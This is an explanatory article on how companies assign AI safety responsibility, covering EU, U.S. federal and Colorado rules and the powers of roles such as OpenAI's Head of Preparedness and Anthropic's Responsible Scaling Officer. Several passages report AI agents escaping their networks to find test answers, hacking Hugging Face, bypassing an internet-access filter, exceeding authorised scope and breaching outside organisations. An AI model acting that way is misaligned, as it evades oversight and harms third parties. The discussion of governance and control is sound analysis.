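# Who Is Responsible for AI Safety in a Company: Safety Executives, Policy Specialists, Ethicists and Technical Reviewers

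## Consequential AI systems and the decisions a company must assign

Responsibility for AI safety in a company consists of the power to decide whether an AI system may run and the duty to answer for the harm if that decision turns out badly. Companies spread both across executives, engineers, lawyers, ethics staff and directors, under job titles that vary from firm to firm. How they divide them hardly matters for most software, because a mistake by something like a spelling checker is only a nuisance. But a program that ranks job applicants or prices insurance can deprive someone of a livelihood, and a few systems could do damage on a far larger scale.

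A consequential AI system is one whose errors or misuse can seriously harm people, whether through single decisions about them or through large-scale damage. Two invented cases illustrate these kinds of harm. In the first, an employer uses a program to score every applicant's résumé, and recruiters interview the twenty applicants with the highest scores. If the program marks people down for gaps in their work history, someone who spent two years nursing a parent loses interview after interview and never learns why. In the second, a company has trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its testers discover that the model can find unknown flaws in the software of hospitals and banks and write working attacks on them. A single release or theft of the model could give thousands of people that ability, even though nobody has made a decision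 about any particular person.

### Three official definitions

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, identifies "high-risk" systems largely through lists. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) distinguishes stand-alone systems, which serve sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, from safety components in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Annex III purposes include biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education, according to *EU AI Omnibus* (2026), a short guide for IT teams.

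A European employer can currently run a high-risk system without owing any of the duties the Act attaches to that label. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation nicknamed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed those duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online guide to the changes, the delay is 16 months for the Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for products, to 2 August 2028.

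In the United States, the nearest federal equivalent binds government agencies, not companies. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued as M-25-21, sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on civil rights and privacy; access to things like schooling, housing, credit and jobs; access to vital government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; or strategic assets. Brookings pointed out in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* that this category merges two from the Biden years, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Harm to one applicant and harm to a power grid therefore fall under the same heading.

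The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies the term "consequential" to decisions rather than to AI systems. A "consequential decision" determines whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets something in one of seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential public services and benefits. Employees and job applicants count as consumers. The act's duties apply when an automated tool "materially influences" the decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The act excludes advertising, content moderation, fraud prevention, and tools that only summarise documents for a human reader. Although health care is a covered domain, hospitals and other bodies subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the act's duties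 except when they hire.

Colorado's first AI act, from 2024, never took effect. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (Jones Walker, 2026) reports that the legislature repealed and replaced it, and that the replacement became law on 14 May 2026, so older guides describe a different law. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 onwards, a date that *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave on 20 November 2026. Enforcement may start later, because the state attorney general was still writing the detailed rules in October, and a federal court had barred the office from opening cases for a set period at the joint request of the parties to a lawsuit.

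The résumé scorer is high-risk in Europe because recruitment is on the list. In Colorado it materially influences a consequential decision because the score determines who gets an interview. In a U.S. federal agency, its classification depends on how officials use the score. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, urged agencies to use more AI in recruitment. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported OPM's view that support for evaluating applicants probably falls outside the stricter "high-impact" category. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that the deciding official must independently review the applicant's record and decide on that basis. If officials merely ratify the output, the use is high-impact.

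So the same program can change category when a manager gets busy and stops opening the files, and this change is hard to audit from outside. The reviewer's diligence is therefore part of the safeguard, and somebody has to be responsible for it.

None of the three definitions fits a frontier model well. Colorado's act concerns decisions about individuals, and it exempts conversational AI if nobody markets or configures the product for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. M-25-21 would apply to an agency that let the model run part of a water system, but because of that use rather than the model's capabilities. The EU's high-risk label also depends on use, though the Act treats general-purpose models as a separate class. The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers companies that place such models on the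 EU market, wherever they are based. A definition based on use doesn't cover a danger that exists before anyone uses the system. Addressing that danger depends heavily on developers' own safety frameworks, which are their published rules on which capabilities they test for and what they must do when a model reaches them.

### Developer and deployer

A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses it on its customers, patients, staff or citizens. The firm that wrote the résumé scorer is the developer, and the employer that runs it is the deployer. The developer knows what data went into the program and where it tends to fail, while the deployer knows the applicants and what happens to their scores.

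The Colorado act requires developers to pass some of that knowledge on. They must tell deployers what the tool is for, which uses are harmful or inappropriate, what kinds of data it was trained on (as far as they know), what its limits are, and how a human should review its output. They must also give notice of significant updates. The deployer has to give the applicant an explanation, but for the technical details it can only repeat what the developer supplied.

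Whether a company counts as a developer or a deployer depends on what it does with the system. If a software vendor reconfigures a general chatbot into a résumé scorer and sells it, the vendor becomes the developer, and the unaffiliated company that made the original chatbot no longer counts as one. A bank that builds a credit model only for its own use would ordinarily be called a developer, but in Colorado it has only a deployer's duties.

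Similarly, when a rejected applicant sues for discrimination under state law, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. The developer is liable only to the extent that the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If an employer takes a program for sorting warehouse shifts and uses it to choose managers, the employer alone is liable. The Colorado General Assembly also voided any contract clause that shifts the damages for one side's own discriminatory acts onto the other, so a company cannot avoid responsibility for a system by buying it from a reputable supplier.

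### The decisions that need an owner

Someone has to make eight decisions over the life of each system. The table lists them for the employer with the résumé scorer and for the developer of the frontier model.

| Decision | Résumé scorer | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Build or buy | Buy a scorer, write one, or keep human screening | Whether to train a model this capable, or license someone else's |
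| Tests it must pass | Compare scores by sex, age and career gaps | Measure its skill at cyberattacks and try to break its safeguards |
| Acceptable remaining risk | How large a gap between groups is tolerable | How likely a successful misuse may be |
| Release | Which vacancies, from what date | To the public, to selected customers, or to nobody outside |
| Limits on use | A low score alone never rejects anyone | No help with attacks, except for vetted security researchers |
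| Monitoring | Who reads the monthly figures | Who watches for misuse, and what counts as an alarm |
| Shutdown | Who may switch it off in the middle of a hiring round | Who may withdraw a model on which customers depend |
| Notifying those harmed | The applicants | Customers, authorities and the victims of an attack |

Accepting the remaining risk and releasing the system are different decisions, though companies often make them in the same meeting. No test eliminates risk, so someone has to accept what remains after the safeguards by declaring it low enough to go ahead. The release decision covers when the system is released, to whom and in what form. If a company sets the launch date first, whoever accepts the risk will feel some pressure to find it acceptable. Under M-25-21, agencies at least record the acceptance separately. Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, a reviewer who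 took no part in its development comments on the impact assessment, and the official who will accept the risk receives the comments and then signs.

Shutdown is perhaps the easiest of the eight decisions to leave without an owner. The memorandum requires agencies to stop using AI when they cannot properly reduce its risks, but an individual official has to shut the system down, possibly in the middle of the night and on incomplete evidence. That official needs to know beforehand that a false alarm will not end their career.

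In Colorado, a deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to tell the person in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. It must also explain how to correct wrong data and how to ask for a human review. Writing this notice requires knowing which version of the tool was running and what it produced, so whoever is responsible for the final decision depends on the people who chose and monitored the system.

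The new act regulates the earlier decisions much less. The 2024 law would have made deployers run a risk management programme and assess the tool's impact every year, but Jones Walker found neither duty in the replacement. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the legislature had removed many of the original safety and testing requirements. Discrimination law still applies to the results, which gives an employer a reason to test, but the company now largely decides which tests to run and how much remaining risk to accept.

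### Expertise, authority, accountability and independence

"Owning" a decision can mean several things. Expertise is the knowledge to judge a system. Decision authority is the recognised power to approve, limit, delay or stop it. Accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome and to bear consequences for it. Independence means having no stake in the decision and not being controlled by people who do.

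Four people around the résumé scorer could each hold just one of these:

- An engineer has tested the program and knows that it penalises career gaps. She cannot stop it, her manager's bonus depends on the launch, and nobody will ask her to answer for it later. She has expertise.
- The head of recruitment can switch the program on with a signature. He has not read the test results, he badly wants his vacancies filled, and he will have moved to another firm before the first complaint arrives. He has authority.
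- A compliance manager's job description makes her answerable for unlawful hiring. She reports to the head of recruitment, does not understand the program, and first heard of it after the purchase. She has accountability, and will probably lose her job.
- A retired judge sits on the company's advisory panel for a fixed fee. He has no interest in the launch and nothing to fear from opposing it, but he knows little about software, has no vote, and will face no consequences if his advice is wrong. He has independence.

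Each of them could truthfully claim some part in the safety of the program. The applicant with the two-year gap still gets no interview.

Official rules combine the four differently. Under the Colorado act, the human reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and not simply default to the tool's output. These requirements cover expertise, authority and some independence from the tool. The reviewer can still be an employee chosen and paid by the deployer, and the attorney general enforces the act against the company.

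Under M-25-21, each federal agency must have a chief AI officer, who both promotes the use of AI and oversees compliance with the safeguards. The officer may waive some of those safeguards for a particular system after giving written reasons. At the Department of Homeland Security, the officer may also waive the department's own prohibitions on certain uses if law and government-wide policy allow it, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, which describes a revised directive. This gives a great deal of authority to someone whose job includes promoting AI, so although the arrangement may well produce faster and better-informed decisions, those decisions are not independent.

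Knowledge of a system, authority over it, accountability for it and independence from it are hard to combine in one person. The people who know a system best have usually built it, and most of them want it to succeed. Outsiders have less to gain from the launch but also understand the system less well. An executive who must answer for a system without the power to stop it can be blamed for a failure but is poorly placed to prevent one. Laws that place duties on named persons settle a small part of the problem. The three lines model offers one pattern for the rest by separating those who run an activity from those who challenge them and those who audit both. For each of the eight decisions, a company still has to work out who supplies the knowledge, who decides, who answers for the result, and who checks the decision without a stake in it.

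## The senior safety executive

A senior safety executive is the senior manager accountable for whether a system is safe enough to run. Few people hold that exact title. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Head of Preparedness, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer. At an insurer or a hospital, a deputy in the risk department may do the job. Because titles vary, it is more useful to ask what the holder can do.

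The senior safety executive's four most important powers are deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, stopping a release, controlling staff and a budget, and taking disagreements to someone above the head of product.

Suppose the frontier model that can write attacks on hospital software has filters that block most requests for such attacks but not all, and the head of product wants to launch it. The safety executive can refuse the risk if the launch has to wait until she signs off or someone more senior overrules her on the record. If the head of product can launch despite her objection, she has only given advice.

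The senior safety executive needs more than sign-off authority to stop a system that is already in use. She may change her mind about a risk a few days after accepting it, for example because a customer has found a way around the filters. She then needs engineers who will stop the system on her order without first asking the head of product for permission.

How much the senior safety executive can learn about a model depends on her budget, especially for computing power, which is scarce at a frontier developer and which testing a large model uses a lot of. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That figure doesn't show who controls the safety share. If the safety executive has to borrow processors from the research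 department, she can run only the tests that the department has room for.

She also needs a way to raise disputes with the chief executive or the board that the head of product cannot block. Without one, the person who wants a launch decides every dispute about it. Few safety executives will have all four powers in full, but one who has none of them is an adviser, whatever her title.

### Neighbouring titles

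| Title | Usually judged on | Question about the frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Senior safety executive | Whether the system seriously harms anyone | Is it safe enough to run? |
| Chief AI officer | Adoption and returns | Where can we use it, and what will it earn? |
| Chief risk officer | The company's total exposure to loss | What could it cost us, and can we bear that? |
| Chief information security officer | Break-ins, thefts and leaks | Who could steal it, or get in through it? |

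The chief AI officer is the easiest to mistake for a safety executive, because the title sounds as if it covers everything to do with AI. *Maturing AI, business impact, and agents galore* (Lazzaro, 2025) describes the job as mainly overseeing a company's AI development and its internal use of AI. Much of that work is persuading and training colleagues. At the financial company Principal, an AI leader was working with the personnel department on an education plan for 130 top executives, alongside courses on data, AI and prompting for every employee (Fortune, 2025).

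Companies increasingly judge chief AI officers by the money AI brings in. Business Chief's *The CAIO in the Hot Seat* (2026) describes a post that has moved from running experiments to responsibility for profit and loss. It also cites a poll in which 80% of chief executives thought their own jobs were at risk if their AI strategy failed to deliver by the end of 2026. Estrada (2026), in *Why CFOs—not chief AI officers—are the secret*, argues for putting the finance chief in charge of AI because 76% of companies organised that way reported great value from it. Only 2% of companies are organised that way, so the 76% may rest on very few firms. An officer under this pressure has a reason not to cancel a project. The same person can both promote AI and oversee its risks, as chief AI officers in U.S. federal agencies do, but then someone else has to challenge their decisions.

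A chief risk officer manages the company's exposure to losses of every kind, from bad loans to lawsuits, and AI is only one of many possible sources. The officer is well placed to work out how large a loss the company could survive, but less well placed to judge harm to people outside it. An applicant whom a résumé scorer rejects for a two-year career gap will probably never sue, so her loss may not appear in the company's accounts.

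The chief information security officer protects systems and data from intruders. For a frontier model, this includes guarding the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, against theft. But a model can be dangerous when paying customers use it, even if nobody has stolen it. At Anthropic, different people hold the security, product and responsible scaling jobs. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) lists Vitaly Gudanets as chief information security officer, Mike Krieger as chief product officer, and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, as chief science officer.

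AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have made it harder to separate safety from security. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Hindustan Times reports that the agents exploited unknown software flaws to escape their networks while looking for the answers to a test. Containing such agents is security work, but whether to keep running them is a safety decision, so the safety and security officers need to agree beforehand which of them can order the agents stopped.

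### How common such posts are

Published counts of chief AI officers differ so widely that they almost certainly measure different things. Business Chief, citing IBM's 2026 study of chief executives, reports that 76% of Fortune 500 firms, the 500 largest American companies by revenue, have a chief AI officer "on the board". Rallies' *76% of Firms Appoint Chief AI Officers* gives the same IBM figure as a share of organisations surveyed, up from 26% a year earlier.

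The survey version is more plausible. A poll of chief executives can establish what share of the respondents' firms have such an officer, but it isn't a census of the Fortune 500. The phrase "on the board" also looks like a slip, since an executive title doesn't imply a seat on the board of directors.

An earlier figure for American companies makes the Fortune 500 version even harder to believe. Rework's *Fortune 500 Companies Are Appointing Chief AI Officers at Record Pace*, a mid-2026 post on a software vendor's blog, puts the share at roughly 19% twelve months before. If both figures were right, the number of firms with a chief AI officer would have risen from about 95 to 380 in a year. Rework's figure includes any executive with an equivalent title, and deciding which titles are equivalent takes a lot of judgement. Outsiders could check a count that listed the 500 firms, the person and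 title found at each, and the date of the search.

The Official Board's *AI takes the lead* uses company organisation charts to count about 14,000 executives in digital, data and AI roles across 45,000 companies. Nearly a third of these executives report directly to the chief executive. The reported average of 1.5 per company can only apply to companies that have at least one, or about 9,000 of the 45,000. Since the count combines heads of digital marketing with heads of AI, it is weak evidence about chief AI officers.

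None of these figures covers senior safety executives. The evidence about them comes from a few named positions at AI developers, two of which are documented well enough to examine closely.

### OpenAI's Head of Preparedness

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 27 December 2025 that the company was looking for a Head of Preparedness. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity and that Altman warned it would be stressful. In 2024, OpenAI had moved an earlier Head of Preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a role focused on AI reasoning, with safety as only a related part.

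In the job listing, OpenAI described the holder as the "directly responsible leader" for measuring dangerous capabilities, setting out how someone could misuse them, and designing safeguards. The holder would lead a small team within the Safety Systems department. They would also refine the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, and make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions".

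Informing a decision means giving someone else grounds for making it. The listing doesn't mention any power to refuse a risk or stop a release, and it describes the holder as "partnering" with other departments instead of directing them. A job advertisement doesn't formally define a post's powers, and OpenAI may have granted more in private. But candidates for a stressful post might expect the advertisement to mention a veto if the post came with one.

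In February 2026 OpenAI gave the post to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said that the two would work together on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Direct access to the chief executive is useful, particularly when a product team is in a hurry, but it depends on how well the two men get on.

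Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of staff, reviews the evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards before launch and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision, can reject the recommendation, and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned to revise its rules, so the details may have changed.

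For the model that can attack hospitals, the preparedness team would measure how good the attacks are and how often the filters fail. The advisory group would recommend releasing the model only to vetted security researchers, and Altman or his delegate would accept that advice or launch more widely. The Head of Preparedness therefore investigates and can influence the advisory group's recommendation, but leadership makes the decision.

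### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic undertook to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its safety framework, in 2023, and kept the post in later versions, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the officer six duties:

- to propose updates to the policy when needed;
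- to approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, on the basis of Anthropic's risk assessments;
- to review major contracts for consistency with the policy;
- to oversee how the company carries the policy out, including whether the work gets enough resources;
- to receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
- to make judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

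The senior safety executive decides whether to approve models and how to interpret the policy. The executive and the chief executive together recommend policy updates, which the board approves or rejects. The senior safety executive also investigates reports of violations.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's most consequential power concerns the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models. Internal specialists write it, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the argument. The officer and the chief executive then together make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for developing or deploying the models. They must promptly send their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power over the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on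 the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve it too.

Neither the policy's procedures nor its governance rules cover a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If both have to approve a decision, either can block it, but if the chief executive can treat the officer's refusal as one opinion among several, the officer has much less power than the wording suggests. The officer interprets the policy, which would help in a dispute over it, though perhaps not against the chief executive.

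Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, but it writes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For other releases, the check is the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and the policy doesn't specify which decisions are relevant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review process for models before the company's own staff use them, so at least some of this checking happens before public release.

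Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They must have a choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Without these alternatives, the officer who approved a model and interpreted the rules would also receive the complaint that the approval had broken them.

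Anthropic describes the reporting procedure in a separate noncompliance policy. AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, points out that this policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, not every kind of unlawful conduct. Outside research partners seem able to use the channel too. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an update that added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

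The current officer, as far as public announcements show, is Jared Kaplan. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that he would succeed Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder who was then chief technology officer. Kaplan is also chief science officer, and Observer says he oversees the development of Anthropic's foundational models along with other technical leaders.

So he helps build the models whose risks he must judge. He presumably understands them very well, which an outsider might not. He would also be hard to push aside, because he is one of seven co-founders who together hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The same article puts the company's expected stock-market value at $1.5 trillion, and a co-founder presumably has a large personal stake in that. In November 2026, shortly before the planned flotation, Anthropic activated part of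 the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. Judgement calls about the policy at such a time could be worth a great deal of money to the people making them.

### Who stopped what in 2026

Both companies halted important work in 2026, which offers a rough test of where the power to stop lies in practice.

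After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios reported that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for models being prepared for deployment. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

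A wider pause followed in September. An agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed U.S. government websites.

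OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised. Reuters relayed this from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had then halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

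Public accounts attribute these four stops to "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", not to a named person. The public record does not seem to show whether Scandinaro or the Safety Advisory Group recommended any of the OpenAI stops, whether Altman ordered them himself, or whether Kaplan approved the one at Anthropic.

The written rules allow some guesses about who made these decisions. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like the process in OpenAI's framework, since a decision about a launch followed a test result. If the company followed that process, leadership decided. At Anthropic, pausing a training environment would plausibly fall under the officer's duty to approve development decisions. Halting tests of the models' hacking skills doesn't fit any of the officer's six duties as clearly, and the security chief may have had as much say as Kaplan.

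Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly claimed some credit for the delay of the company's powerful Mythos model. When a critic, Nathan Calvin, challenged him to say what Anthropic stood for, Amodei listed the delay among the costly things the company had done for safety. The exchange appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on thezvi by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. It shows that Amodei defends the delay in public, but somebody else may well have proposed it.

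This is decent evidence that both companies will hold back work at considerable cost, but very weak evidence about their safety executives. To learn whether a safety executive can stop a release, we would need a case in which she wanted to stop it and the chief executive did not, and companies have strong reasons to keep such cases private. The same difficulty applies to restarting work. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, but it matters which people in the company have to be confident.

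### Whether the safety executive needs a veto

A safety executive who cannot veto a release may do little except take the blame. The company benefits from the appointment at once, because customers, regulators and staff see a respected person in charge of safety, while launches can go ahead much as before. If a release then causes harm, the company can dismiss her. After losing two arguments, she will probably save her objections for the worst cases, and the product team will take her silence about the rest as consent.

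OpenAI's listing gives this objection some support. Whoever holds the role is to "own" the preparedness strategy from end to end, which sounds like accountability for the result, but leadership still makes the decision. However, nothing on record shows OpenAI using the role to deflect blame. Madry's move in 2024 shows only that the company can reassign the person in the role.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the chief executive must make the final decision. He sets the launch date and the budget and can usually replace the safety executive, so he is responsible for a disaster no matter who approved the release. If she had the final say, he could press for speed all year and then blame her for the result. She might also refuse too often. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can help hospitals repair them, but an executive who answers only for harm has little reason to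 count that benefit.

Amodei's own writing gives the reply some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. That willingness has to come from the chief executive, who could otherwise get round a reluctant subordinate, for instance by narrowing her job or choosing a more agreeable successor.

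The reply is convincing about who should answer for a release, but it doesn't follow that the safety executive should only advise. A chief executive can be responsible for the decision and still be required to give the board written reasons for overruling her. That record prevents him from claiming that nobody warned him and protects her from blame for a risk she refused to accept. The requirement is a small burden on the company unless he overrules her often, in which case the board ought to know.

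Anthropic's joint determination goes further on paper. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the 2026 policy as creating "veto points" at which the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust could each block a big advance in capabilities. But he also thinks the whole arrangement depends on trust, because Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes. Any rewrite requires the board's approval, though, so neither Kaplan nor Amodei could do it alone.

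The strength of a safety officer's veto depends on the rule behind it. Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and an officer who refused a release could point to that promise. The company dropped it in February 2026. Kaplan himself defended the change, telling Time magazine that "unilateral commitments" made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but an officer who wants a pause today usually has to win an argument with colleagues about how strong the evidence is, and those colleagues may be just as expert and much keener to launch.

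Job security probably matters as much as the wording. Kaplan shares the final say and has a founder's votes, but he also helps build the models. Scandinaro came from outside and, judging by the published documents, has neither a final say nor special protection. A company could combine the strengths of both positions by choosing someone who does not run model development and letting only the board dismiss that person.

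It could also let the safety executive stop any release or running system on her own authority for, say, three days. The chief executive could lift the stop early only by sending the board his reasons and hers. A false alarm would cost three days of revenue. That is worth it for the frontier model, since nobody can recall an attack once someone has used the model to write it. The stakes are lower for the résumé scorer, but a stop is still manageable because recruiters can read applications themselves for three days.

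## The policy specialist

A policy specialist writes the rules that an AI system must follow, or deals with lawmakers and regulators on the company's behalf. Companies use the word "policy" for three jobs. Public policy staff try to shape the laws that apply to a whole industry. Product policy staff write rules for customers, such as a ban on using a chatbot to plan violence. Safety policy staff write rules for the company itself, mainly its safety framework.

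Three kinds of policy specialist work on the frontier model that can write attacks on hospital software. A public policy specialist talks to legislators who want developers to obtain a licence for such models. A product policy specialist decides whether a hospital's own security staff may ask the model for an attack on the hospital's network, and how they must prove who they are. A safety policy specialist works out how good at hacking a model has to be before the company must guard its weights more closely. At the employer with the résumé scorer, one lawyer probably does all three jobs.

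### OpenAI's appointments

OpenAI's Product Policy team has recruited two people who have spent years working against particular kinds of abuse. People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer* reports that John Buckley leads child safety policy. He came from the LEGO Group and had earlier worked on child safety at Google, YouTube and Facebook. Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's programmes against terrorist and extremist organisations, works to stop people from using AI for violence or political manipulation. Deciding what a chatbot may tell a 14-year-old requires an understanding of how adults approach children online, with little need for legislative expertise.

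Product rules can be quite specific. Anthropic changed its usage policy, effective November 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that, for high-risk health, legal and financial uses, the new policy requires customers to involve a person with the authority to review and change the model's recommendations.

Jill Hazelbaker's new role as OpenAI's chief corporate affairs officer is closer to public policy. UA.News' *Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to join OpenAI* reports that she will run global communications from early December and try to strengthen trust in the company's mission. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI taps former Uber executive Jill Hazelbaker to lead corporate affairs*, describes the job more broadly as shaping how OpenAI deals with the public and institutions that influence AI's future. She may not supervise the staff who lobby on particular bills.

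She will report to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to Constantin's *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (2026). Brockman also took over the ChatGPT product business in July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), so the executive in charge of public trust will report to the executive in charge of the product. The safety teams instead report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety.

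People Matters doesn't say who the Product Policy team reports to, which would be useful to know. If Buckley's team reports to Brockman, for example, Buckley would need Brockman's agreement to keep teenagers out of a popular feature, even though Brockman's product would lose those users.

### How Anthropic writes a safety rule

Anthropic publishes each version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can track how a rule changes. Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, which replaced the whole text on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI. The original policy consisted of if-then promises that Anthropic would have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability. Writing such a rule means naming a harm, wording a threshold, choosing a test for that threshold, setting a response, and deciding who may make exceptions or change the text.

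Anthropic's rule on automated research illustrates the whole process. It addresses the risk that AI models will take over the work of AI researchers and improve later models so quickly that other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, emerge before anyone has prepared for them.

The threshold has been much harder to word. In March 2025 Anthropic set two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the company would then have to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached this level, but that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the lower level and its requirement for a written argument in version 3.0 of the policy.

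Under version 3.4, Anthropic treats the threshold as met in either of two situations. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has "dramatically" accelerated. Acceleration counts as dramatic if all of the following hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress in AI capabilities, compared with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help;
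- the automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power;
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

A doubling here means two years' progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Its effective scale then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the pace it grows by a factor of about 81 in one year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

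Since October 2024, Anthropic has asked for an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold instead of letting any single test settle the question, because tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Technical reviewers supply the measurements, and the policy specialist has to say which ones would count as evidence.

Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work, and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to assess its models' tendencies and to get better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. It recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which a developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state or the developer's own chief executive could use or steal a model to cause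 a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone.

Anthropic finished some of its own part early. It had launched the security projects by April. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal of outperforming the outside testers who look for vulnerabilities as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic set that goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself. Promises that a company expects to keep whatever happens are more credible than very ambitious ones, but they also make less difference when the company crosses the threshold.

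Exceptions need no special permission. Anthropic may depart from the safeguards it has described in a Risk Report if it tracks the noteworthy departures and reports them, generally in a later Risk Report. The board, which has to approve any change to the policy itself, consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust about it. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It used this procedure often in 2026:

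| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry, dropped the pause commitment, introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals |
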